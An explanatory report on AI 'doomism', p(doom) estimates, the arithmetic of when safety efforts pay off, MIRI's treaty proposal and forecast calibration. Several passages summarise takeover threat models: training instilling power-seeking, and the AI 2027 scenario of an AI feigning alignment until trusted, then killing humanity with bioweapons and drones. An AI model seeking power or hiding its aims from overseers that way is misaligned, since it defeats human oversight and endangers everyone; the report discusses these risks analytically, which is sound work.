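# Healthy concern and doomism about advanced AI

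## What does "AI doomism" mean?

AI doomism, in the strict sense, is the belief that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe whatever anyone does. People use the word, and the more common "doomer", far more loosely. They apply them to researchers who put the chance of human extinction at one in ten, to protesters against AI, and even to people who expect AI to destroy a lot of jobs. Most people given the label think something can still be done, and many dislike the label.

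The argument is about advanced AI, meaning existing or expected AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as intended. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

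Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lays out the usual argument for expecting a catastrophe in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, partly in order to disagree with it. Developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power is one of a few strategies that help with nearly all of them. So training may teach the model a general habit of seeking power, which it then carries into the real world at people's expense. If the model is also far more capable than people, they may never get that power back. Amodei thinks this argument rests on hidden assumptions, above all that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly. But he accepts a looser version, in which nobody fully controls what training produces, some of the resulting strange behaviors will be persistent and destructive, and a capable enough model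 could do enormous damage with them.

Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a long-standing skeptic, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, offered 10 to 20 percent but added that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates also refer to different outcomes. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two figures that could each be taken as his p(doom): about 50 percent that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20 percent that AI takes over.

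### Where the word came from

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about peak oil, whose members expected oil extraction to fail and society to collapse soon after. The word covered both members who had resigned themselves to collapse and those who were stocking up for it. One of the latter, an Army Ranger named Chris Lisle, urged his fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude. Ten years later, users of the image board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had "simply stopped trying".

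The climate debate sharpened the idea. In 2019 Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that climate catastrophe could not be averted, and commentary on the essay introduced "doomer" to a general audience. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, claimed in his self-published paper *Deep Adaptation* that a near-term breakdown of civilization was unavoidable. By March 2020 readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times. The climate scientist Michael Mann called its "doomist framing" a new strain of "crypto-denialism" that would lead to the same inaction as outright denial. Mann did not dispute that climate change is dangerous, but he objected to telling people that it was too late.

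In the climate debate, "doomer" usually means someone who says it is too late, as opposed to someone who says the problem is grave and worth solving. That contrast mostly disappeared when people began using the word about AI, where they mostly apply it to the second group. P(doom) had been a dark in-joke among a small online community since about 2009. In 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public, newspapers picked up the joke, and "doomer" became a convenient name for anyone with a worrying P(doom).

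### Five things people mean by it

Sometimes the label only means that someone thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put his p(doom) at 70 to 80 percent in April 2025. That estimate is very grim, but it still leaves a 20 to 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is large enough to be worth working for.

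Certainty is a stronger claim, and Yampolskiy comes closest to it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. He compares controlling a superhuman, self-modifying system forever to building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the most complex software ever written would have to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, and that a failure would allow no second try. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

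Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome, whatever its probability. Clear cases are hard to find in the AI debate, but perhaps the nearest is Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College. According to WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, he has put off risky surgery for a potentially fatal brain condition because he thinks a superhuman AI is likely to end humanity anyway. This is a bet about his own remaining years, based on a high probability and a short horizon, and someone could make the same bet while campaigning hard for a treaty. Miller's account of the race between labs is more fatalistic. He says Musk can reason that if superintelligence is going to kill everyone, someone else will build it a week later, so holding back gains the world almost nothing. Here the sense that one's own choice makes no difference leads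 a person to build superintelligence, without any despair.

"Doomism" can also refer to an apocalyptic style. Posters from the protest group Stop AI read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". The AI Futures Project's website, *AI 2027*, has a scenario in which an AI releases "a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities" and drones kill the survivors. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, compares these with a long post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave "maybe 20%" to the possibility that within a year misaligned AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. Shlegeris hedged this so heavily that, in Wennerberg's view, the warning got lost. His post is much drier than the other examples but describes events about as bad, which suggests that tone is a poor guide to what somebody believes.

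Finally, people use "doomer" for anyone more worried than they are. *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears* (Struyk) reports how David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded to a warning that AI could push unemployment as high as 20 percent. That warning was about the labor market, not extinction. Sacks has also blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). By September 2026, President Trump was calling AI doomerism a hoax, along with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, as Basu (2026) describes in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Part of Trump's grievance was that AI executives kept asking for regulation, which fatalists would have little reason to do. People who worry about AI risk use loaded labels too. *Time Has Run Out for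 AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) borrows "deniers" from the climate debate, which makes doubt about AI risk sound like a refusal to look at data.

### Amodei's definition

In his essay, Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean, in part, "believing doom is inevitable", a belief he calls both false and self-fulfilling. More broadly, he means thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", and he notes that he had earlier warned against treating AI's benefits as a prophecy of salvation. He associates doomerism with 2023 and 2024, when he thinks some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent through sensationalist social media accounts, using language that recalled religion or science fiction.

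Either part can occur without the other. Yampolskiy comes very close to arguing that doom is inevitable, and he reasons from premises about software bugs and the limits of formal verification. A critic can dispute those premises, for instance by asking whether survival really requires perfect control forever, but they are not devotional. The *AI 2027* scenario is as lurid as science fiction, yet it is named "Plan D", which suggests that there are other plans.

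The half about style is also hard to apply. Amodei's own essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, describes the arrival of powerful AI as humanity's rite of passage, and says near the end that survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul". Those passages shouldn't count as doomism. But although Amodei had defined doomerism in order to avoid it, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) put him on the doomer side when it sorted the debate into two teams. It set him, as the man warning that AI could wipe out humanity, against Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense.

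Amodei also says the loud voices of 2023 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. This complaint doesn't belong with his other two, because someone who truly believed doom was inevitable would have no reason to call for any action.

### Alarmism is a different mistake

Amodei is describing alarmism there, which means warning of a greater danger than the evidence supports. A doomist's mistake is instead to believe that no one can change the danger.

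Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if labs and governments do nothing, and 4 percent if they make a serious effort. An alarmist puts the chance at 60 percent and demands the effort. A doomist thinks the effort would not change the chance. Better evidence about the danger would correct the alarmist's estimate, but no amount of it would correct the doomist's mistake, which is to overlook the six percentage points the effort would remove. The doomist lacks efficacy, the belief that an available action would work and that one can take it. In practice the doomist ends up acting like the complacent, who worry or prepare less than the evidence supports, and this was Mann's complaint about Bendell.

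Most of the loud warnings of September 2026 also called for action. The summary of Futrelle's article reads "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month with a post accusing AI firms of "gambling with our lives", and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* records what followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, wrote that the industry needed to slow down. Two months earlier, roughly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to build tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, dismissed the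 mood as a "doom loop". The AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. If Marcus is right, Coxon and Hubinger are alarmists, but that wouldn't make them doomists.

### The case against the label

Some people who work on AI safety would drop the word "doomer", mainly because it turns a belief held on the present evidence into a kind of person. It is easier to dismiss a person than an argument, and once people are divided into doomers and non-doomers, changing your mind means changing sides in front of your friends. The label also usually comes from outsiders and echoes the sneer in "OK boomer". It is vague as well. Even among people who use it without malice, some reserve it for those with a p(doom) above 80 percent, while others apply it to anyone seriously worried, even at about 5 percent. Others mean the group around Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate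 Soares, who expect extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI.

The reply is that people need some name for a movement with money and a political program, and no better one has caught on. "AI pessimist" would include critics who despise the whole idea of doom. The writer Rob Bensinger has suggested labels based on the probability a person gives to doom ("wary" for roughly 2 to 20 percent, "alarmed" up to 80, "grim" beyond that). These are much clearer, but hardly anybody uses them. A few people have adopted the insult as a name for themselves. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) uses it to mean that he went from being excited about AI to being "extremely concerned", and he explains, subject by subject, why each of his old beliefs changed. His account is some evidence, though from only one person, against the worry about frozen identities.

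A broader objection is that there aren't two camps to name. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make this case in *Views on AI aren't binary*, beginning with the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to pause the training of the largest models for six months. Other researchers on AI's harms criticized the letter for favoring speculative dangers over present ones, and onlookers concluded that the field had split in two. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that this picture combines many separate questions: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how much influence anyone has over how a technology develops. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. They also warn that sorting people into camps makes stereotyping easier and deprives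 a debate of "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because nobody expected it. Their argument is based on the published debate, not on a survey of what people think.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, the two contradicted each other outright in 82 percent of pairs, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on human relationships. So on existential risk, the podcast's guests do form something like two sides, but the sides differ mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what the technology can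 do now, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. "Doomer" describes that dispute badly because the word suggests a temperament.

Dividing people into doomers and boosters also leaves some people out. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call the two groups "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that autonomous, powerful AI is inevitable. People who reject that belief, as these three do, can be as hostile to the AI industry as anyone without belonging to either group.

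From here on, this report uses "doomism" narrowly, to mean treating catastrophe from AI as inevitable or beyond influence, so that ordinary effort seems pointless. Many writers call this "doomerism". A high p(doom) or a lurid style is not enough to qualify. Its opposite, healthy concern, is worry that is proportionate to the evidence, open to revision and directed at something that can be done. Whether worry is proportionate depends partly on calibration, or how closely the probabilities people state match how often such things happen. Awkwardly, the narrow meaning of doomism fits very few of the people who get called doomers.

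## Is someone who expects catastrophe a doomist?

Expecting catastrophe does not by itself make someone a doomist. The case for acting depends much more on how far action lowers the risk than on how high the risk is.

Let p0 be the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes some particular effort, such as a safety program, and p1 the probability if somebody does. Let L be the size of the loss and c the cost of the effort, in the same units. The effort is worth making when

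(p0 − p1) × L > c

Suppose Asha, Boris and Carol disagree about a safety program. Asha thinks it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 4. Boris thinks it would cut the risk from 95 percent to 90. Carol, the only fatalist of the three, also puts the risk at 95 percent but thinks the program wouldn't change it. If catastrophe means the death of all eight billion people now alive, Asha expects the program to save 80 million lives on average, Boris 400 million and Carol none. So Boris has five times as much reason as Asha to pay for it, although most people would call Boris a doomer and Asha a moderate.

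Someone who put the risk at 5 percent and thought nothing could change it would have as little reason as Carol to fund the program, but nobody would call that person a doomer. A survey that collects only p(doom) estimates can't be used to distinguish Boris from Carol.

### Whose effort?

The value of p1 depends on who is making the effort. Carol might accept that a worldwide agreement would cut the risk to 10 percent and still despair because she can't bring one about. In her 2014 paper *Climate Change: Against Despair*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon discusses this personal kind of despair. She distinguishes the thought "whatever I do will make no difference" from the thought "something would make a difference, but I am unable to do it".

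McKinnon answers the claim that nothing I do matters with a thought experiment from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A torture machine has a thousand switches, and each adds a current that seems too small for the victim to feel. With all of them on, the victim is in agony, so at least one switch must have made a difference the victim could feel. McKinnon argues that my emissions might likewise be the ones that make climate change worse. She also says that people often confuse inability with unwillingness. Someone is able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up, and failing to summon the will to try doesn't show that they would fail.

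This shows that p0 − p1 is above zero, or at least that nobody can be sure it is zero. It doesn't show how large the difference is, which the inequality depends on. McKinnon knows this, and says she is defending hope rather than optimism, since hope requires only that success be possible. Her advice about what to hope for is more useful here. No individual can stop climate change, and she thinks anyone who hopes to do so personally should give up that hope. The right question is "can I make a difference?" The same applies to an engineer or a voter who worries about AI.

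Acting alone may achieve less in a race between AI labs than it does on climate change. Cutting a ton of emissions helps whatever others do. But if one lab holds back and a rival builds the same system a week later, as in Jim Miller's account of the race, the restraint delays the system by only a week. Most of the value of such restraint lies in the chance that it persuades others to hold back too.

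### Pessimism, despair and anxiety

The philosopher Mara van der Lugt, in *Pessimism*, calls it "deeply mistaken" to equate pessimism with fatalism or giving up. One of her examples is Albert Camus, a central figure in the pessimist tradition and also one of the West's most politically committed philosophers. She traces both words to the eighteenth century, when Jesuits coined them as insults, "optimism" for Leibniz's claim that this is the best of all possible worlds and "pessimism" for the opposite view.

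She accepts that a real worry lies behind the mistake. People who are convinced that things will get worse whatever they do may well end up doing nothing, but so will people who are convinced that things will turn out fine regardless. Both groups do nothing because they are confident that action makes no difference. She develops the alternative in her 2025 book *Hopeful Pessimism*. According to a review in the magazine Inside Story, a pessimist in her sense may expect the bad outcome while hoping that it won't happen.

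This is of limited help with AI. Van der Lugt says that most philosophical pessimists refuse to assume progress but don't predict the worst, whereas the most pessimistic writers on AI predict it with great confidence. Camus shows that a dark view of life needn't stop anyone from acting, but he never had to decide how hard to work on a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

McKinnon accepts that giving up is sometimes right. Someone who discovers that her aim is impossible, or nearly so, is better off dropping it, and despair is tragic only when that judgment is wrong. Menges and Altehenger defend despair more strongly in *The Value of Climate Despair*, arguing that it is a particularly apt way of recognizing how bad things already are. This is plausible for the climate, where people have real losses to mourn, but it applies poorly to human extinction, which hasn't happened.

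Anxiety may be a better response than either hope or despair. In *The Anxious Mind*, Kurth (2018) describes it as an unpleasant response to "problematic uncertainty", meaning a danger or challenge that may or may not be real. It makes people cautious and prompts them to look for information. The neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, for example, stops cutting away a tumor when he starts to feel more anxious. Kurth is most interested in what he calls practical anxiety, the unease people feel over a hard choice, such as whether to move a mother with Alzheimer's into the kind of nursing home she has always dreaded. On this account, anxiety is fitting when the threat is real but uncertain, and useful when there is still something to decide. Asha and Boris have something to decide, but Carol doesn't, because she thinks no choice will matter.

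Some evidence supports this picture. Kurth and Pihkala (2022), in *Eco-anxiety*, review studies in which people read news stories that challenged their views on subjects such as immigration. Readers who became anxious looked for more information than those who became angry, and did so with a more open mind. In a survey of climate skeptics, people who were unsure whether climate change was real worried more and supported more environmental policy than people who were sure it wasn't. This is only a correlation, and it compares uncertain people with people who are certain there is no danger. Kurth's theory suggests that certainty of disaster would also blunt practical anxiety, but the survey of skeptics couldn't test that. Kurth and Pihkala accept that intense anxiety can end in burnout, hopelessness or avoidance, but they think milder anxiety is more typical and that people can learn to manage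 it.

### When the odds are very bad

The comparison between Asha and Boris was too favorable to Boris. For the risk to fall from 95 percent to 90, the program has to double the chance of survival, from 5 percent to 10. On Asha's estimate, the chance of survival has to rise only from 95 percent to 96. It would be odd if the same program helped so much more if Boris's estimate were right than if Asha's were.

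It may be more realistic to think of an effort as multiplying the chance of survival. Suppose survival requires three things, each with an independent one-in-ten chance: researchers learn to align superhuman AI, companies wait until they have done so, and nobody steals a dangerous model in the meantime. The chance of survival is then 0.1 percent. A research program that doubles the chance of solving alignment raises it only to 0.2 percent, because the other two requirements will probably still not be met.

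Odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe. At 50 percent they are one to one, and doubling them to two to one gives a survival chance of about 67 percent. The same doubling is worth very different amounts depending on where it starts:

| Chance of survival | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
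| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 |

So the same work adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival when that chance starts at 50 percent as when it starts at 0.1 percent. An extreme pessimist therefore has much less reason to do ordinary safety work than someone who puts survival at 50 percent, even though the pessimist isn't a fatalist. An extreme optimist also has much less reason to do it.

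Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely still has some reason to try to improve the odds. With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, which would justify a very expensive research program. But nobody can tell a 0.1 percent chance of survival from a 0.2 percent chance, or check that a project raised one to the other, and it is hard to stay motivated by such a small difference.

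A very high risk of catastrophe also makes terrible measures look justified. If the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people is 5 percent, the expected number of deaths is 400 million, so a measure certain to kill a billion people can't be worth it, even if it removes the risk entirely. If the risk is 95 percent, the expected number is 7.6 billion, and a measure that killed a billion people and cut the risk for everyone else to 75 percent would lower it to 6.25 billion. This arithmetic counts only deaths and uses guesses as if they were facts, but it shows how somebody can get from a high p(doom) to something monstrous without being fatalistic at any step.

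Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* in 2023, drew criticism partly because he seemed to reason this way. He wanted governments to be willing to attack a data center that defied a ban on large training runs, even at some added risk of nuclear war. He didn't call for a strike on any particular target or for attacks by individuals. Still, the policy makes sense only to someone who thinks the alternative is much worse than a higher risk of nuclear war.

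### "Death with dignity"

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked for years on aligning superhuman AI. On April 1, 2022, he announced that its new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The announcement was partly an April Fools' joke, but he meant the argument. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that even doubled, it would round to zero percent. People find it hard to work for such a small gain, so he proposed measuring success by the log-odds of survival (the logarithm of the odds). Every doubling of the odds then counts as one "bit" of dignity, whether it raises the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 0.2 or from 50 percent to 67.

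*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* describes three ways to keep working when success looks nearly impossible. People can change their psychology, which seldom works. They can change their beliefs and decide that something will probably save them. Or, as Yudkowsky proposed, they can change their goal from survival to improving the odds of survival. He objected strongly to changing one's beliefs. He thought people who assume a scheme will work because otherwise everyone is dead have stopped living in the real world and are badly placed to use any luck that turns up there. His solution resembles McKinnon's advice to replace "can I solve this?" with "can I make a difference?"

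Measuring progress in log-odds instead of probability doesn't change how one person should rank projects, since whatever raises the probability of survival most also raises the log-odds most. But it does help show how efforts combine. Starting from a 0.1 percent chance of survival, one doubling of the odds adds only 0.1 percentage points, but ten doublings bring the chance to about 51 percent, and the tenth alone adds almost 17 points. Work that looks pointless alone may therefore matter a great deal if enough other people also succeed. Yudkowsky recognized this possibility and told readers not to get their hopes up.

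However, log-odds don't measure whether gaining a bit is worth the effort, and Yudkowsky's own behavior fits the table above. He wrote that he had worked hardest, partly burning out, when survival looked closer to 50 percent, and that he was now trying a little less hard. That is a sensible response to his estimate, but it also shows that extreme pessimism can reduce effort even in someone who firmly rejects fatalism.

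He rejected the suggestion that dignity meant accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle, calling it ridiculous because it would not improve the odds. He also ruled out lying to the public and desperate unethical schemes. He argued that people who invent such schemes tend to dismiss every counterargument by saying that everyone is doomed anyway, and that the schemes usually do harm. This is a good answer to the arithmetic about a billion deaths, because the figure most likely to be wrong there is the 75 percent, the benefit that a desperate person wants to believe in. But the answer relies on readers sharing his scruples, and he admitted that some of his self-described fans might not.

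Others disliked the slogan "dying with dignity" more than the reasoning behind it. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and should maximize its log-odds of survival. But he found the slogan "demotivating and depressing" and preferred the card player's advice to play for the draw that could still win the game. Both slogans recommend the same actions, so the choice between them depends on which one keeps a given person working.

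Yudkowsky and MIRI have kept working. In the *Transcript* of a session with the podcast Bankless, an interviewer asked Yudkowsky about a line attributed to someone at MIRI, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." He answered, "what else is there to do?" By 2024 MIRI had lost confidence in alignment research and moved its main effort to policy and communications, to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

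### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

That campaign's best-known product is the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, though it is easy to mistake for a prophecy. They claim that building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, will kill everyone if developers use "anything remotely like current techniques". *Book Review* largely approves of the book and would add only a "probably" before "dies".

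*Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, summarizes the argument. Researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point. Current methods give people very little control over which future such an AI would steer toward, and most of the many futures it could steer toward would be bad for humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a future in which superintelligence treats people well is so specific that it won't happen unless something powerful is aiming for it. They therefore argue against splitting the difference between hopeful stories and gloomy ones. They compare the hopeful outcome to a prediction that in two hundred years exactly eight whales will exist, all of them purple. Someone could write hundreds of stories that end that way without making the odds fifty-fifty.

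But developers are trying to make AI that treats people well, while nobody is trying to make eight purple whales. So the argument depends heavily on its claim about how well developers can control what training produces. Amodei also thinks nobody fully controls this, but he thinks careful developers can get close enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still influence whether catastrophe happens. They put p0 close to certainty if development continues and p1 far lower if the world stops it, which is an unusually large effect to expect from a single policy. They write that humanity can "hit the brakes", and that with a lot more time it might even learn to build superintelligence safely. Elsewhere on the If Anyone Builds It website, they answer "No" to the question "Is the situation hopeless?"

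Their proposal is drastic but quite detailed. According to *Resources for Chapter 13*, the only real path forward is a long global ban on advanced AI development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* spells out how it might work:

- Countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. They would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance to a new international agency, which could monitor them and order a pause. Smaller runs would need no approval.
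- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility under the agency's monitoring. That is twice the limit the book suggests.
- Countries would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into these facilities.
- The agency could authorize exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

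The authors describe the numbers as guesses and point out that they aren't experts in international law.

So they still see a great deal to do, all aimed at one result. They advise against smaller first steps, such as building the ability to shut down AI research later, because they think the situation is already out of hand. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything other than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* takes this to mean that he considers safety testing and research into how models work internally meaningless. That probably goes too far. In 2022 he still credited such research with a little dignity, and MIRI's technical governance team is drafting plans for governments that prefer smaller steps.

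This isn't doomism, because Yudkowsky and Soares think people can prevent the catastrophe and explain how. But like doomism, it makes most ordinary safety work look nearly pointless. An engineer who believed them would have little to do except resign and campaign for a ban. If she came to believe that governments would never agree to one, she would be in Carol's position.

They also say their proposals don't depend on their extreme estimate. Even someone persuaded only that "maybe it's fifty-fifty", they write, would have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10 percent.

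They are right that a 50 percent chance of extinction would justify aggressive action, but it is less clear that it would justify a ban. Suppose careful development would cut that risk to 15 percent and a ban would cut it to 10. Supporters of the ban then have to weigh a five-point advantage against decades of lost medicines and the difficulty of enforcement. If the risk is 95 percent and careful development only cuts it to 90, a ban that cuts it to 10 is clearly better. Dismissing everything short of a ban therefore requires an estimate close to theirs.

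### Is AI a roll of the dice?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a view he has encountered since his early years in the field, that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He considers this fundamentally wrong, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that nobody can get the risk to exactly zero, but the right choices can make it "very small".

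Quoting p(doom) as a single figure encourages people to think of catastrophe as a roll of the dice, because the figure averages over choices that nobody has made yet. Someone who says 25 percent might think the risk is 5 percent if labs are careful and 45 percent if they are careless, with both equally likely. When people repeat the figure without this reasoning, it sounds like a property of the technology.

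Amodei's point is a good reply to Carol, but a much weaker one to Boris, who already thinks the risk can change, or to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the world to refuse to roll. They can agree that choices matter and still deny that careful choices bring the risk anywhere near "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic conclusion more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make things much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and thinks that by racing toward it Anthropic leads others to race too.

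A pessimist can also ask who makes these choices. Amodei writes that the risks depend on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Someone at a frontier lab can influence how it trains a model, but most people can't, and the odds may look fixed to them even if Amodei can change them. They can influence the risks mainly through what their governments require of the labs.

Amodei is himself close to fatalistic about stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". If it is infeasible, campaigning for a ban would not reduce the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares think roughly the same about building superintelligence carefully. Amodei says he believes safe AI is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A pessimist would want to know what evidence could change Anthropic's mind, and whether that evidence would arrive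 in time.

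## Can anyone tell whether worry about AI is calibrated?

People can only partly tell whether worry about AI is calibrated. They can check a forecast of AI progress once its date has passed, but they can't check a forecast of human extinction that way. To judge someone's p(doom), readers have to look at that person's record on nearer-term questions and the quality of the argument.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten. Researchers often score individual forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that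 year. The Millennium Problems are a handful of famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. An OpenAI model solved one in September. The forecast therefore scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

One very bad score proves little, because a calibrated forecaster who gives each of twenty different events a 5 percent chance should expect one of them to happen. If exactly one does, that forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0475, while someone who said 0 percent every time would average 0.05. It therefore takes many questions to distinguish a person who thinks something is unlikely from a person who thinks it is impossible, and whether AI will cause extinction is a single question.

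Evan Hubinger has estimated a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. If humanity is still here in 2036, a forecaster who said 10 percent will get a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 1 percent will get 0.0001, both excellent on a scale where 0 is perfect. A reader who had trusted the two equally would have reason to shift only to about 52–48 in favor of the one who said 1 percent. If extinction had happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so a forecast of zero always gets the best score among those that can be scored.

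The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert forecasts by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting for the result. The economist Tim Harford writes in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Nobody would be left to check that forecast if it came true.

### Forecasts of smaller disasters

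Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which people can observe and from which they may learn something about larger ones. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports several such forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions about politics and economics. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the median member of the public said 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters also gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which puts the chance of one by then at roughly a third.

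The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the chances of harms of many sizes. In September, their median forecast was a 6 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Human experts had said 2 percent a few months earlier. In July, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, but no benchmark can test a model on catastrophes that have never happened.

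A good record of forecasting small disasters is evidence of skill at forecasting large ones only if both have similar causes. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, waits until people think they have solved alignment, and then kills everyone. If AI behaved like that, there might be few small disasters beforehand, and the forecasters who had correctly predicted so few would be the most misleading about the risk of a large one.

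### What the surveys asked

The largest surveys of people who publish AI research come from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Respondents who were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or an equally lasting and severe loss of power for humanity, gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others were asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same result, and their median was 10 percent. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could bring about that result. The more specific wording probably made the danger easier to imagine.

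AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and released the results in September 2026. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), 1,580 researchers took part, most of them academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that putting the question this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replied to critics in general that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. The critics have a point about the wording, which combines two outcomes that a respondent might rate very differently. Someone who thinks AI will end up running the world but treat people well could reasonably give a high number,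 and newspapers would report it as a fear of extinction.

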